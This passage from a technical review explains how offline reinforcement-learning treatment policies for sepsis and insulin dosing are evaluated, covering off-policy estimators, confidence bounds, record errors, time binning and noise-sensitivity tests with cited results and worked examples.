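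Simulating patient stays from a fitted model also predicts outcomes without weights. This method gave Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy its impossible value of 70.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust (DR) estimation starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with reweighted outcomes. In the version that *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced, the calculation runs backwards from the last decision:

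$$\hat{V}_t = \hat{V}(s_t) + \rho_t \left[\, r_t + \gamma \hat{V}_{t+1} - \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) \,\right]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio for the single decision at step *t*, and $\hat{V}(s_t)$ and $\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)$ come from the model. The bracket is the model's error on what actually happened. The final estimate averages the results for the first step over all patients.

Suppose a policy makes a single decision, with survival scored as 1 and death as 0. The model predicts 80% survival on the recommended treatment, but the true rate is 70%. Doctors gave that treatment to a quarter of patients, so each of those patients gets a weight of 4. Patients who received something else contribute the model's prediction, 0.8. A patient who received the recommended treatment contributes 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.6 if they survived and 0.8 − 4 × 0.8 = −2.4 if they died. The average over all patients is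 0.7, which is correct even though the model was wrong. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the corrections average out to zero. The method is called doubly robust because only one of its two parts, the model or the weights, needs to be right.

In hospital data both are usually wrong. If the researcher in this example also estimates the doctors' probability as 0.1 instead of 0.25, the weight becomes 10 and the estimate falls to 0.55, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected model's estimate.

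Gottesman and colleagues compared two importance sampling estimators with two doubly robust estimators over 50 random splits of their patients. One of each kind was weighted, meaning that it divided by the sum of the weights, and the other was not. The unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The weighted doubly robust estimator gave plausible values and suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors'. Weighted importance sampling (WIS), which uses no model, showed no such advantage. The advantage in the doubly robust estimate probably came from its model, which was far too optimistic.

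Some researchers report several estimates together, which can expose an error that affects only one of them. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for instance, reports weighted importance sampling (WIS), fitted Q evaluation (FQE), a weighted doubly robust estimate and a simulated one. All four use the same records, though, so a cause of death that doctors saw but nobody recorded would bias them all.

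### Can the estimates at least rank policies?

A researcher choosing among candidate policies needs to rank them correctly but doesn't need their exact values. Tang and Wiens tested how well off-policy evaluation (OPE) ranks policies in a sepsis simulator with five patient variables and eight treatment combinations, where they could calculate each policy's true value. They trained 96 policies on 10,000 simulated patients, varying the network size, learning rate and amount of training. They ranked the policies with OPE on another 10,000 simulated patients and repeated the whole process ten times.

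FQE ranked the policies most accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.89 against the true order (1 would be perfect). WIS reached 0.74, the simulated estimate 0.66, and the weighted doubly robust estimator 0.64, which was worse than either of the methods it combines. The learning algorithm's own Q-values gave correlations below 0.3, so they are a poor guide for choosing which policy to keep.

The policy ranked first by the doubly robust estimator could score more than 0.5 below the best candidate on a scale from −1 to +1, a gap of roughly 25 percentage points in survival. But every method usually had an excellent policy in its top five. Tang and Wiens therefore propose using weighted importance sampling (WIS), which takes little computation, to narrow the 96 policies to 24, then ranking those with fitted Q evaluation (FQE). This did about as well as FQE alone, except with only 500 evaluation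 patients, when WIS was too noisy to produce a good shortlist.

A method can rank policies well but estimate their values badly. WIS scores spanned almost the whole range from −1 to +1, although the policies' true values were all above zero, while the simulated estimate put nearly every policy close to zero. The test was also easier than one using hospital records would be, because treatment in the main experiment was random, which gives excellent coverage, and the simulated records had no noise or missing values. When Tang and Wiens replaced random treatment with near-optimal care that varied less, the choice of policy became slightly worse.

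Luo and colleagues ran their comparison on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, where nobody knows the policies' true values. They compared ten policies on nine measures, in 13 patient groups, with three reward functions and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Half of the policies were deliberately naive, such as random treatment or the maximum dose for everyone. If an estimator ranks one of these above the doctors, the estimator is probably wrong.

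The table gives some of their results for a reward that subtracts an early-warning score (between 0 and 1) at every step and another 1 if the patient dies. A perfect score is therefore 0, and the doctors' actual average was −4.39.

| Policy | WIS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum dose for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs for anyone | −4.58 | −1.55 |
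| Supervised copy of the doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 |

Random treatment scores higher under WIS than the doctors and three of the four trained policies. The doubly robust estimates are stranger, with every policy far above the doctors and maximum doses for everyone at −0.19, a score that would mean patients were hardly ill. If the exact dose matters little in sepsis, random treatment could do about as well as doctors, which could explain a small difference in the WIS column but not near-perfect health on maximum doses.

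WIS also gave the same score, −4.58, to BCQ, to a policy of giving no drugs, and to a policy that alternates between treatments. The most likely explanation is that the same few patients dominated all three estimates.

The results depended on the reward, and the trained policies generally beat the naive ones when only survival counted. Luo and colleagues also found that, for patients whose risk was falling fast but unsteadily, CQL scored well above the supervised copy on WIS (−1.90 against −3.01) and agreed slightly more with what the doctors had done. They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning may help particular patients. That is possible, but most of the evidence comes from the same estimators that had ranked random treatment above the doctors.

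### Plots of mortality against dose

Many papers also include a simpler form of evidence, a plot of mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The curve is typically U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the difference is zero. This pattern alone does not show that following the policy saves lives.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for their learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. The three curves were similar, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

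Sicker patients receive higher doses, which can make a harmful policy look safe. Suppose mildly ill patients receive about 50 mL of fluid and 5% of them die, while severely ill patients receive about 1,000 mL and 40% die. A policy that recommends 30 mL for everyone will be close to the actual dose for the first group and far from it for the second. On a plot of mortality against the difference between recommended and actual doses, patients whose dose was close to the recommendation die an eighth as often as the others, even though the policy would withhold nearly all fluid from the patients who needed it.

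The way researchers group doses makes this worse. The usual grid has one level for no drug and four levels that each hold a quarter of the nonzero doses. Since most doses are small and a few are very large, all but the top level lie close to zero on the plot. A policy's curve then looks like the curve for no treatment, except where the policy recommends the highest dose. Equal-width levels would avoid this but leave very few records at the high doses. Gottesman and colleagues advise against such plots and recommend asking clinicians whether the policy's choices make sense.

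### Lower bounds, and how many patients they need

A single estimate of a policy's performance doesn't show how wrong it might be. High-confidence off-policy evaluation (OPE) instead calculates a lower bound that the policy's performance should exceed with a given probability, such as 95%. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, describes an algorithm for which the user chooses a minimum acceptable performance and an acceptable risk δ. The algorithm keeps the probability of returning a policy below that minimum to at most δ.

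Hoeffding's inequality shows what a strict guarantee costs. If each patient's contribution to the estimate lies within a range of width *b*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average of *n* contributions is within

$$b\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

of the true value. For survival scored as 0 or 1, *b* is 1 without reweighting, and an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 patients. With importance sampling, *b* is the largest possible weight, and the number of patients grows with its square. The next table assumes that doctors gave the recommended treatment at least 20% of the time in every state.

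| Decisions per patient | Largest weight | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 18,000 |
| 2 | 25 | 461,000 |
| 3 | 125 | 11.5 million |

At 18 decisions the requirement exceeds the number of people who have ever lived. Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds because it allows for the worst distribution within the range, and sharper methods exist. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) gives tighter bounds using normalized weights, but only for one-off decisions.

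Most researchers use approximate bounds, such as those from the bootstrap. This method draws patients from the dataset at random, with replacement, recalculates the estimate of the policy's value, and repeats this thousands of times. The lower bound is the value that 95% of the estimates exceed. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), the bootstrap can reduce the data needed about tenfold. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used weighted importance sampling (WIS) with 10,000 bootstrap samples to compare its policy with clinicians' choices on 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV.

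However, the bootstrap can only resample patients already in the dataset, no matter how many samples it draws. If 25 patients match a policy and all of them survived, WIS estimates 100% survival in every bootstrap sample that includes any of them, so the lower bound is also 100%. But if the true survival rate were 89%, all 25 would still survive about one time in twenty.

Choosing among many policies weakens the guarantee further. If a researcher calculates a 95% lower bound for each of 500 policies, about 25 of those bounds will be too high, and the policy with the highest bound is more likely than most to be one of them. The AI Clinician's developers chose their policy this way, which is one reason their test on a second database mattered. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, propose a procedure for data that keep arriving. It splits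 each new batch into training and test records, and approves the policy only if the policy's bootstrap lower bound exceeds the value of current practice. Each test uses fresh records, so repeated attempts don't gradually fit the policy to one test set.

No number of patients makes these bounds cover confounding or a wrong model of the doctors' choices. They measure sampling error alone.

The easiest way to tighten a bound is to evaluate a policy that differs less from the doctors' choices, as Gottesman and colleagues recommend. Suppose a policy never raises the doctors' probability of choosing a treatment by more than 5% in relative terms, so a 20% chance can rise to at most 21%. After 18 decisions the largest possible weight is 1.05¹⁸, or about 2.4, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about 4,300 patients. Many databases are that large, but such small changes may not improve survival enough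 to detect with 4,300 patients.

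## What errors do clinical records contain, and what do they do to a policy?

A Q-value can be wrong even when it rests on plenty of patients, because the records themselves contain errors. Some arise when staff write the record, and others when researchers convert it into states, treatments, rewards and time steps. An error that is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it averages out as the dataset grows. An error that pushes every estimate the same way is a bias, and it stays. For an estimate from *n* patients, the typical error is

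$$\sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

and more patients shrink only the second term. Of the six errors in this table, only one averages out.

| Part of the model | Example | Effect of more patients |
|---|---|---|
| State | A cuff misreads blood pressure at random | Bias stays: treatment depends too little on pressure |
| State | Nobody ordered a lactate test | Bias stays: its direction depends on how the researcher fills the gap |
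| Treatment | The chart shows a different dose from the one given | Bias stays: treatments look more alike than they are |
| Reward | The outcome score contains random error unrelated to treatment | Averages out |
| Reward | Follow-up ends before some patients die | Bias stays: treatments that only delay death look good |
| Time | A reading taken after a treatment counts as part of the state before it | Bias stays: fast-acting treatments look worse |

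### Inaccurate readings

Random misreadings of blood pressure don't average out. Suppose a drug helps patients with low pressure and harms those with high pressure. Some patients with a low reading really have normal pressure, and some with a normal reading really have low pressure. Each group in the records is therefore a mixture, which makes the drug's effect look more similar across the groups than it is. A larger dataset doesn't fix this, because its groups are mixed in the same way.

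When the benefit of a treatment is a straight-line function of one patient characteristic, random error multiplies the slope of that line by

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $\sigma_e$ that of the reading error. Liu and He (2024), in *Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Replicated Observations Available for Error-prone Covariates*, simulated this for Q-learning. A dynamic treatment regime is the statistician's name for a policy. The true slope was 1, the characteristic had a standard deviation of 1 and the error one of 0.9, so λ is 0.55 and the estimated slope should fall short by 0.45. It fell short by 0.460 on average with 500 patients and by 0.446 with 2,000.

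Quadrupling the size of the datasets halved the standard error, from 0.097 to 0.049, but barely reduced the total error, from 0.470 to 0.449. The estimates therefore looked more certain but were almost as wrong. The 95% confidence interval contained the true slope in 0.6% of the smaller datasets and in none of the larger ones.

To correct for measurement error, Liu and He tested regression calibration, which replaces each reading with an estimate of the true value. For a single variable with mean μ, a reading *w* becomes μ + λ(*w* − μ). If true pressures average 75 with a standard deviation of 10 and the cuff's error has a standard deviation of 5, λ is 0.8 and a reading of 55 becomes 59. Estimating λ requires repeated readings of the same patients.

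The next table shows how the same reading error affected treatment in a simulation with two decisions and 2,000 training patients. Each figure is the share of new patients for whom the learned rule picked the right treatment at both decisions.

| Rule learned from | New patients' true values known | New patients measured with error |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 77% | 64% |
| Average of the readings | 88% | 72% |
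| Calibrated readings | 96% | 72% |

Calibration helped a great deal when the true values were available for new patients, but did no better than simple averaging when they weren't. A rule learned from cuff readings already allows for the cuff's errors, so it suits patients measured with the same cuff, but it becomes wrong on a ward that measures blood pressure more accurately with an arterial catheter. Spicker and Wallace (2019), in *Measurement error and precision medicine*, found much the same pattern with a different learning method.

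Spicker and Wallace also point out that when a pressure is misread, the doctor responds to the recorded value but the patient's body responds to the true one. The recorded value is therefore the right one for estimating the behaviour policy but not for predicting outcomes.

Both pairs of researchers tried calibration on STAR\*D, a large trial of depression treatments in which clinicians and patients each scored the patient's symptoms. In Spicker and Wallace's analysis of 283 patients, the clinicians' scores suggested that the best first treatment depended on the patient's preference. The patients' own scores suggested that the best second treatment depended on how fast symptoms had been changing. Neither result remained statistically significant when the analysis treated the two scores as imperfect measurements of the same illness. Because calibration also widens the confidence intervals,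 it may have hidden a real effect. Still, anyone with only one of the scores would have reported a rule that the other score didn't support.

### Tests that nobody ordered

Most laboratory values are missing from most time steps because staff take blood only when they have a reason to. A missing lactate value usually means that a doctor looked at the patient and saw no need for the test, so it is often a sign that the patient was doing well.

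Filling in missing values can destroy that information. Suppose doctors measure lactate in 100 very sick patients, whose average is 4, and give them all vasopressors, and 30 die. They neither test nor treat another 100 patients, and 3 die. If a researcher fills in the missing values with the average of the measured ones, both groups have the same average lactate. Mortality at that level then appears to be 30% with vasopressors and 3% without, so the policy learns to withhold vasopressors from patients with high lactate. Other variables in the state would separate some of these patients, but ten times as much data would leave the two mortality rates unchanged.

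Another common way to fill gaps in a record is to carry the last value forward. This works for an infusion pump, which keeps running at the last rate set. It works less well for blood tests, because if a patient recovers after a lactate of 4.1 and clinicians therefore don't retest, the record still shows 4.1. The records then contain patients who look ill, receive little treatment and survive.

Researchers can add a variable that shows whether staff did the test, or how old the result is. This keeps the information but also puts the doctor's suspicion into the state. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) describes this problem in the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, among 77,000 adults in hospital. The system looked accurate when the evaluation included predictions made after clinicians had suspected sepsis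 and begun testing or treating patients for it. A treatment policy that relies on the same signal would misjudge patients at a hospital that tests everyone on admission.

Researchers can also avoid filling gaps altogether. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) presents a dataset of insulin decisions in intensive care that describes a patient as a list of events, each with a type, a value and the number of minutes since it happened. A neural network takes this list as input, so researchers don't have to invent values for tests that nobody did, though the network can still learn from which tests are on the list.

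### Treatments that differ from the chart

A chart can show a dose that the patient didn't receive, or omit one that they did, such as fluid given in the ambulance. If such errors are random, they make treatments look more alike. Suppose 90% of patients survive on one treatment and 80% on another, with equal numbers on each, and the chart swaps the labels for 10% of each group. The recorded survival rates are then 89% and 81%, and adding more patients with the same error rate doesn't correct them.

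Mislabelling distorts estimates for rare treatments more than for common ones. In Ji and colleagues' states, with about 6 records of the recommended treatment and 155 of the most common one, mislabelling 2% of the common treatment's records as the recommended treatment would add about three false cases, making up about a third of the recommended treatment's apparent records. If patients given the common treatment usually survived, such errors could make a dangerous rare treatment look safer than it is.

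Even a perfect chart doesn't list decisions in the form that reinforcement learning needs. Frost and Harris note that records have no entry for a decision to leave the treatment alone, so they assumed that staff make a decision at every glucose measurement. They looked for a change in the insulin rate from 5 minutes before each measurement to 30 minutes after it, or until shortly before the next measurement if that came sooner. They counted a change of less than 0.25 units an hour as "maintain". This gave them 376,310 decisions from 12,209 patients.

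This rule is sensible, but it mislabels slow responses. If a nurse raises the insulin rate 40 minutes after a high reading, the dataset records a decision to maintain the old rate. When the glucose then falls, the improvement is wrongly attributed to maintaining that rate.

The usual sepsis grid also loses information by using only the highest vasopressor dose in each time step. A patient who received that dose for ten minutes has the same treatment label as one who received it for four hours.

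### Outcomes

Random error in the reward averages out over many patients if it is unrelated to the treatment and has a mean of zero. In a small dataset, it still adds to maximization bias. In the earlier example of 25 equally good treatments with ten patients each, scoring error with a standard deviation of 0.3 would raise the expected overestimate for the best-looking treatment from about 0.25 to 0.31.

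A poor choice of outcome causes lasting bias. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) gave a reward of +100 for patients who were alive at discharge or at the end of the recorded period, at most 52 hours after the onset of sepsis. A treatment that kept a patient alive only until the third day would therefore earn the full reward. With this outcome, 5.9% of patients counted as dying, compared with 23% in Choudhary and colleagues' data from the same database. The two groups of patients differ, but the short follow-up probably explains much of the gap.

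### Why the clock matters

Doctors act in response to events, and staff take measurements at irregular times. The standard Markov decision process has regular time steps, so researchers usually divide each stay into windows of equal length and summarize what happened in each, which is called binning. Frost and colleagues found binning in 43 of the 50 studies they reviewed. Of the other seven, three had regularly spaced data, three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced, and only one modelled the actual intervals.

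Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, warned that binning data into fixed time steps biases models used for decisions, and proposed models that work in continuous time. *The role of discretization scales in causal inference with continuous-time treatment* (2023) similarly concludes that, without strict assumptions about the underlying process, fixed steps inevitably introduce some bias into causal estimates in general. The paper adds that this bias matters more as studies grow and standard errors shrink.

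The bias is easiest to see when measurements and treatments from the same window form one row of the data. Consider three patients between 08:00 and 12:00, again with invented numbers:

| Patient | Pressure readings | Vasopressor | Average pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55, then 75, 78, 80 | Started after the first reading | 72 |
| B | 55, then 56, 54, 55 | Started after the first reading | 55 |
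| C | 71, 73, 72, 72 | None | 72 |

Patients A and B were in the same condition when their doctors decided to treat them, but only A responded to the drug. Because the blood pressure averages include three readings taken after that decision, the data show A as a patient with normal blood pressure who received a vasopressor for no obvious reason.

The algorithm now compares A with C, who was never in shock. Patients like A die more often than patients like C, so at a pressure of 72 the drug appears to do harm. At a pressure of 55, the drug looks useless because the treated patients are those like B, for whom it failed. The patients who responded have a higher average pressure, so they are no longer in this group. The error is worst for drugs that work quickly, since more of their effect falls inside the window.

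At the bedside, the policy must choose a treatment at 08:10, when the only pressure reading is 55. It applies what it learned from patients whose pressure averaged 55 over four hours despite treatment. Testing on held-out records won't reveal the problem if the researcher binned them the same way.

This is look-ahead bias, in which later information leaks into the description of an earlier state. Frost and colleagues credit the finding to Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, whose paper *Off by a beat* (2026) studies how such misalignment affects sepsis policies. The recommended correction is to take the state from the window immediately before the treatment window, as Sun and Tang do.

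### When the correction reverses cause and effect

Taking the state from the previous window removes look-ahead bias but can hide the reason for a treatment. Suppose a patient's glucose averages 8 mmol/L between 08:00 and 12:00. At 12:05 it is 14, and at 12:19 a nurse raises the insulin rate. The data pair the extra insulin with the earlier average of 8. The reading of 14 belongs to the next state, so it looks like a result of the insulin. An algorithm trained on enough cases like this will learn that insulin raises glucose.

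Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on continuous insulin infusions. They found 39,342 pairs of events in which a glucose reading above 10.0 mmol/L was followed by an increase in insulin, and 2,049 in which a reading below 3.9 mmol/L was followed by a decrease or stop. They then binned the records into windows of one to four hours, taking each state from the preceding window. If both events of a pair fell into the same window, this binning reversed their order.

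This happened to over 70% of the pairs because staff respond quickly, with a median delay of 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. The share rose with the width of the window. If a 14-minute delay starts at a random moment, both events fall into the same one-hour window about 77% of the time and the same four-hour window about 94% of the time.

Binning the insulin records also hid many dangerous glucose readings by averaging them with others. For example, a reading of 3.2 followed by one of 9.0 averages 6.1, which is normal. Binning merged separate decisions too, so an increase and a later decrease could become one moderate dose that nobody had chosen.

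The advice to use the preceding window is compatible with the warning about its effects. A doctor usually makes a decision partway through a window, after some measurements and before others. Including the whole window therefore brings in measurements affected by the treatment, but excluding it omits the measurements that prompted the decision. Frost and colleagues accept that using the preceding window prevents look-ahead bias, and they did so when they binned their data.

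If a researcher has to use windows, the one before each decision is probably a better choice than the four hours after it, because a hospital can't base a decision on measurements it doesn't have yet. But the preceding window still leaves out what the doctors were responding to, which is a form of confounding.

Keeping the original times avoids the choice. Each decision then has a state made up of everything recorded before it, and the interval until the next decision can vary. This is a semi-Markov decision process. If Δ*t* is the length of the interval and *r* the discounted reward collected during it, the target for the Q-value becomes

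$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Frost and Harris used γ = 0.999 per minute, which weights the next state's value at 99% if it comes ten minutes later and 89% if it comes two hours later. Ordinary Q-learning would discount both equally.

### A trial with 30 virtual patients

Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes to find out how much binning harms a policy, because they could test a bad policy there without risk to real patients. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator in place of animal studies for some insulin systems. They used 18 of its 30 virtual patients for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for the final test.

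A program trained by online reinforcement learning stood in for the clinician. The team stopped its training early, at 70–80% of its best performance, to leave room for improvement. The program chose insulin rates at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours and produced 10 million recorded steps. The team made four versions of these records: the original, one that treated every 10 minutes as a separate decision, one binned into 2-hour windows and one into 4-hour windows. They trained behaviour cloning, IQL and CQL 50 times on each version and used the resulting policies to treat the test patients.

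With the original timings, IQL and CQL did substantially better than the simulated clinician. With four-hour windows, every method did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than the same method trained on the original records. Results with two-hour windows were in between, and no policy trained on binned data beat the clinician. With behaviour cloning on binned data, almost every stay ended early, which happens in this simulator when glucose falls below 0.6 or rises above 33.3 mmol/L.

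The dataset was too large for a shortage of records to explain these failures. The conservative methods, IQL and CQL, didn't prevent them either, because binning had changed what the data appeared to support.

Off-policy evaluation did not detect the problem. On the binned records, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times what the policies later achieved. On the original and 10-minute records, its predictions for IQL and CQL were reasonably accurate. A research team with only the binned records would have seen a large predicted improvement over current care and might have used it to justify a trial.

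The 60% figure may not apply to hospitals. The simulated clinician acted at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. Its decisions were about 65 minutes apart on average, so each four-hour window merged three or four of them. In the test, the policies made decisions either every 10 minutes or at the irregular intervals, so a four-hour policy never acted every four hours. Some of the loss may therefore come from using a policy at a pace it wasn't trained for. A hospital could make the same mistake, since doctors don't wait for the next window to ask for advice.

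### Would shorter steps be enough?

Shorter windows blur the data less, but they divide the same stay into more decisions. Sun and Tang compared windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. They learned every policy with BCQ, which excludes treatments that doctors rarely chose in similar states. To compare the policies fairly, they tested each one on records binned at all four lengths, converting its doses between lengths.

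The table gives their results for the more stable of two versions of BCQ. The WIS scores are estimated survival percentages, and the clinicians' score was 94.09.

| Policy's step | WIS on 1-hour records | ESS | WIS on 4-hour records | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 | 48 | 94.87 | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.26 | 47 | 94.87 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.58 | 26 | 94.92 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.33 | 50 | 94.37 | 144 |

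Sun and Tang conclude that the 1-hour and 2-hour policies were the best and most stable overall. They discount the 4-hour policy's high score on 1-hour records because its effective sample size was too low. But the advantage of the 1-hour and 2-hour policies is small. On 1-hour records, the confidence interval is 94.1 to 98.0 for the 2-hour policy and 91.6 to 96.4 for the 8-hour policy. On 4-hour records, the four policies are almost indistinguishable. With the other version of BCQ, which modeled the doctors' choices with a neural network, no step length was consistently best.

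Shorter time steps reduced the effective sample size. An 80-hour record contains 10 decisions at 8-hour steps and 80 at 1-hour steps. For the policies in the table, the effective sample size was over 300 with 8-hour steps and at most 50 with 1-hour steps, from a test set of about 2,760 stays.

Step length may still matter a lot despite these small differences, because Sun and Tang had only binned records to test on, and in the virtual trial that kind of evaluation failed to detect a large loss. One-hour steps would not solve the problem for insulin, because most of the staff's responses would still fall into the same window as the reading that prompted them.

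## How is a policy's sensitivity to noise measured?

Researchers can rarely tell which entries in a hospital's records are wrong, but they can add errors and see how the policy changes. They choose a type of error, such as misread blood pressures or wrongly charted doses, and several error rates, such as 10%, 20% and 30% of the recorded steps. They corrupt a copy of the training records at each rate, train a policy on each copy, and test all the policies on the same unaltered data. Both the added errors and the training involve chance, so each rate needs several runs. Testing four types of error at three rates, with ten runs each, requires training 120 policies, plus ten more with no added errors.

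The size of the errors matters as well as their number. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, corrupted 30% of the steps with noise on a scale of one standard deviation, and several later papers copy this design. In the version in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a corrupted value moves up or down by a random amount of up to one standard deviation. If mean arterial pressure has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, a reading of 65, the usual threshold for vasopressors, could become anything from 55 to 75.

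Hospital records already contain errors, so adding noise measures the effect of further errors and can't show how good a policy learned from perfect records would be. Independent random noise is also a poor imitation of many hospital errors. A researcher would have to delete lactate values mainly from patients who looked well to imitate missing tests, and move events in the record to imitate timing errors.

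### Errors in training and errors at the bedside

Errors in the training records change the policy that the algorithm learns, while errors in the data recorded at the bedside give the policy a wrong description of the patient without changing the policy itself.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) used virtual patients to test the effect of errors in readings of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, taken during treatment. With exact readings, the ordinary policy held off progression for 50.35 months on average. With noisy readings, this fell to 32.96 months, and the harm rate rose from 0.2% to 14.4%. A second policy, trained with random errors in the PSA readings, held off progression for 45.94 months with exact readings, 4.4 months less than the ordinary policy, and for 44.49 months with noisy readings, 11.5 months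 more.

Protection against one kind of error, such as corrupted training data or noisy observations during testing, may not help with the other. Xu and colleagues trained several methods on corrupted data and then added noise to what the policies observed during testing. RORL, a method designed for such noise, failed because of the corrupted training data.

Random variation in treatment can be deliberate and accurately recorded. The paper on the MedGym simulators, *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds small random changes to the doses when it generates training data. The simulated patients respond to the changed doses, so the records stay accurate and cover more treatments. The records would be wrong if the same random changes were made only to the doses in the chart.

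### Value lost and recommendations changed

Let $\bar V(\varepsilon)$ be the average value of the policies trained at noise level ε. The loss of value is

$$L(\varepsilon) = \bar V(0) - \bar V(\varepsilon)$$

The slope of this curve shows how much performance drops as more errors are added. Suppose survival is 88% with no added errors, 84% with 10% of the steps corrupted and 83% with 30% corrupted. Survival falls by 0.4 percentage points for each of the first 10 points of corruption, then by only 0.05 for each of the next 20. A single test at 30% would not show that most of the drop comes from the first 10%.

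Many papers report the loss as a percentage, and that percentage depends on where the scale's zero is. A fall in survival from 75% to 70% is a loss of 6.7%. If survival scores +100 and death −100, the same fall lowers the average score from 50 to 40, a loss of 20%.

The second quantity is the share of recommendations that change, or flip rate. For *n* patient states $s_i$ it is

$$F(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\pi_\varepsilon(s_i) \neq \pi_0(s_i)\right]$$

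where $\pi_0$ is the policy trained without added noise, $\pi_\varepsilon$ is the one trained with it, and the bracket counts 1 when they disagree. In this invented example, noise changes the recommendations for 400 of 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Recommendation without added noise | Estimated survival | Recommendation with added noise | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | No vasopressor | 95% | No vasopressor | 95% |
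| 200 | Low dose | 85% | High dose | 84% |
| 200 | High dose | 70% | Low dose | 70.5% |

Estimated survival falls only from 88.0% to 87.9%, although 40% of the recommendations have changed. The changes do no harm if the two doses are equally good, but the estimates may be too imprecise to detect a difference between them. If the high dose would save only 75% of the second group, the new policy would result in 18 more deaths than estimated.

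A low flip rate can also mislead. If noise changes the treatment of only 20 patients, but their survival rate falls from 90% to 40%, ten more of them die. Reporting only the flip rate or only the change in survival can therefore hide a serious problem.

The flip rate needs a baseline, because policies can differ even without added noise. In Gottesman and colleagues' 2018 experiments, new starting positions for the clustering changed 74% of the recommendations. In that case, a 74% flip rate after adding noise would not be evidence of sensitivity to noise. Recording the size of each change also helps, since a switch from no vasopressor to the maximum dose matters more than a switch between neighbouring doses.

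### How many runs are enough?

Each training run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) reports results from five seeds in simulated phase I trials, which look for a safe dose of a new drug. The rate of correct dose selection ranged from about 0.538 to 0.581 across the seeds. This spread was wider than the estimated sampling error of the test set, so adding test patients would not have removed it.

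Comparing algorithms using only a few training runs often shows improvements that don't exist. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Agarwal and colleagues on video games, in which comparing averages from five runs per game gave a false positive more than half the time. They recommend discarding the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. This makes comparisons steadier, but a hospital would use a single trained policy, which could come from the worst quarter, so a clinical paper should also report its worst run.

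To measure how much a policy depends on which patients happened to be in the records, researchers have to resample the training patients and train a new policy each time. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead compares its policies on 1,000 bootstrapped test sets. The policies stay the same across these sets, so the spread in results reflects uncertainty about their value.

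### Tests on clinical policies

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, measured how much a sepsis policy depends on modelling choices, but didn't add noise to the records. They used data from 7,956 MIMIC-III patients and a dueling double deep Q-network, which separates the value of the patient's condition from the advantage of each treatment.

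Their standard version used one-hour steps, included past treatments in the state, and rewarded immediate improvements in predicted 30-day survival. A neural network called an LSTM summarized each patient's history. They varied these choices, trained each version with five random seeds, and compared how often the policies recommended each of the 25 treatments.

| Change | Effect on the recommendations |
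|---|---|
| Past treatments left out of the state | A vasopressor at every step; vasopressor use up by a factor of 1.6–1.8 and fluid use by 1.7–3.1 |
| Four-hour steps | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluid alone 34% less often |
| Reward for long-term outcomes | High fluid doses more often; in one version, the maximum dose 40% of the time |
| GRU, a similar network, instead of the LSTM | Fluids much more often |
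| Different random seeds | Similar use of fluids, but varying use of vasopressors |

Only the first result has a clear explanation. Doctors withhold fluid from patients who have already had a lot, because more could cause fluid to build up in the lungs. A model whose inputs exclude past treatments can't account for this cumulative harm, so heavy treatment looks better than it is. All three earlier sepsis policies of this type left out past treatments.

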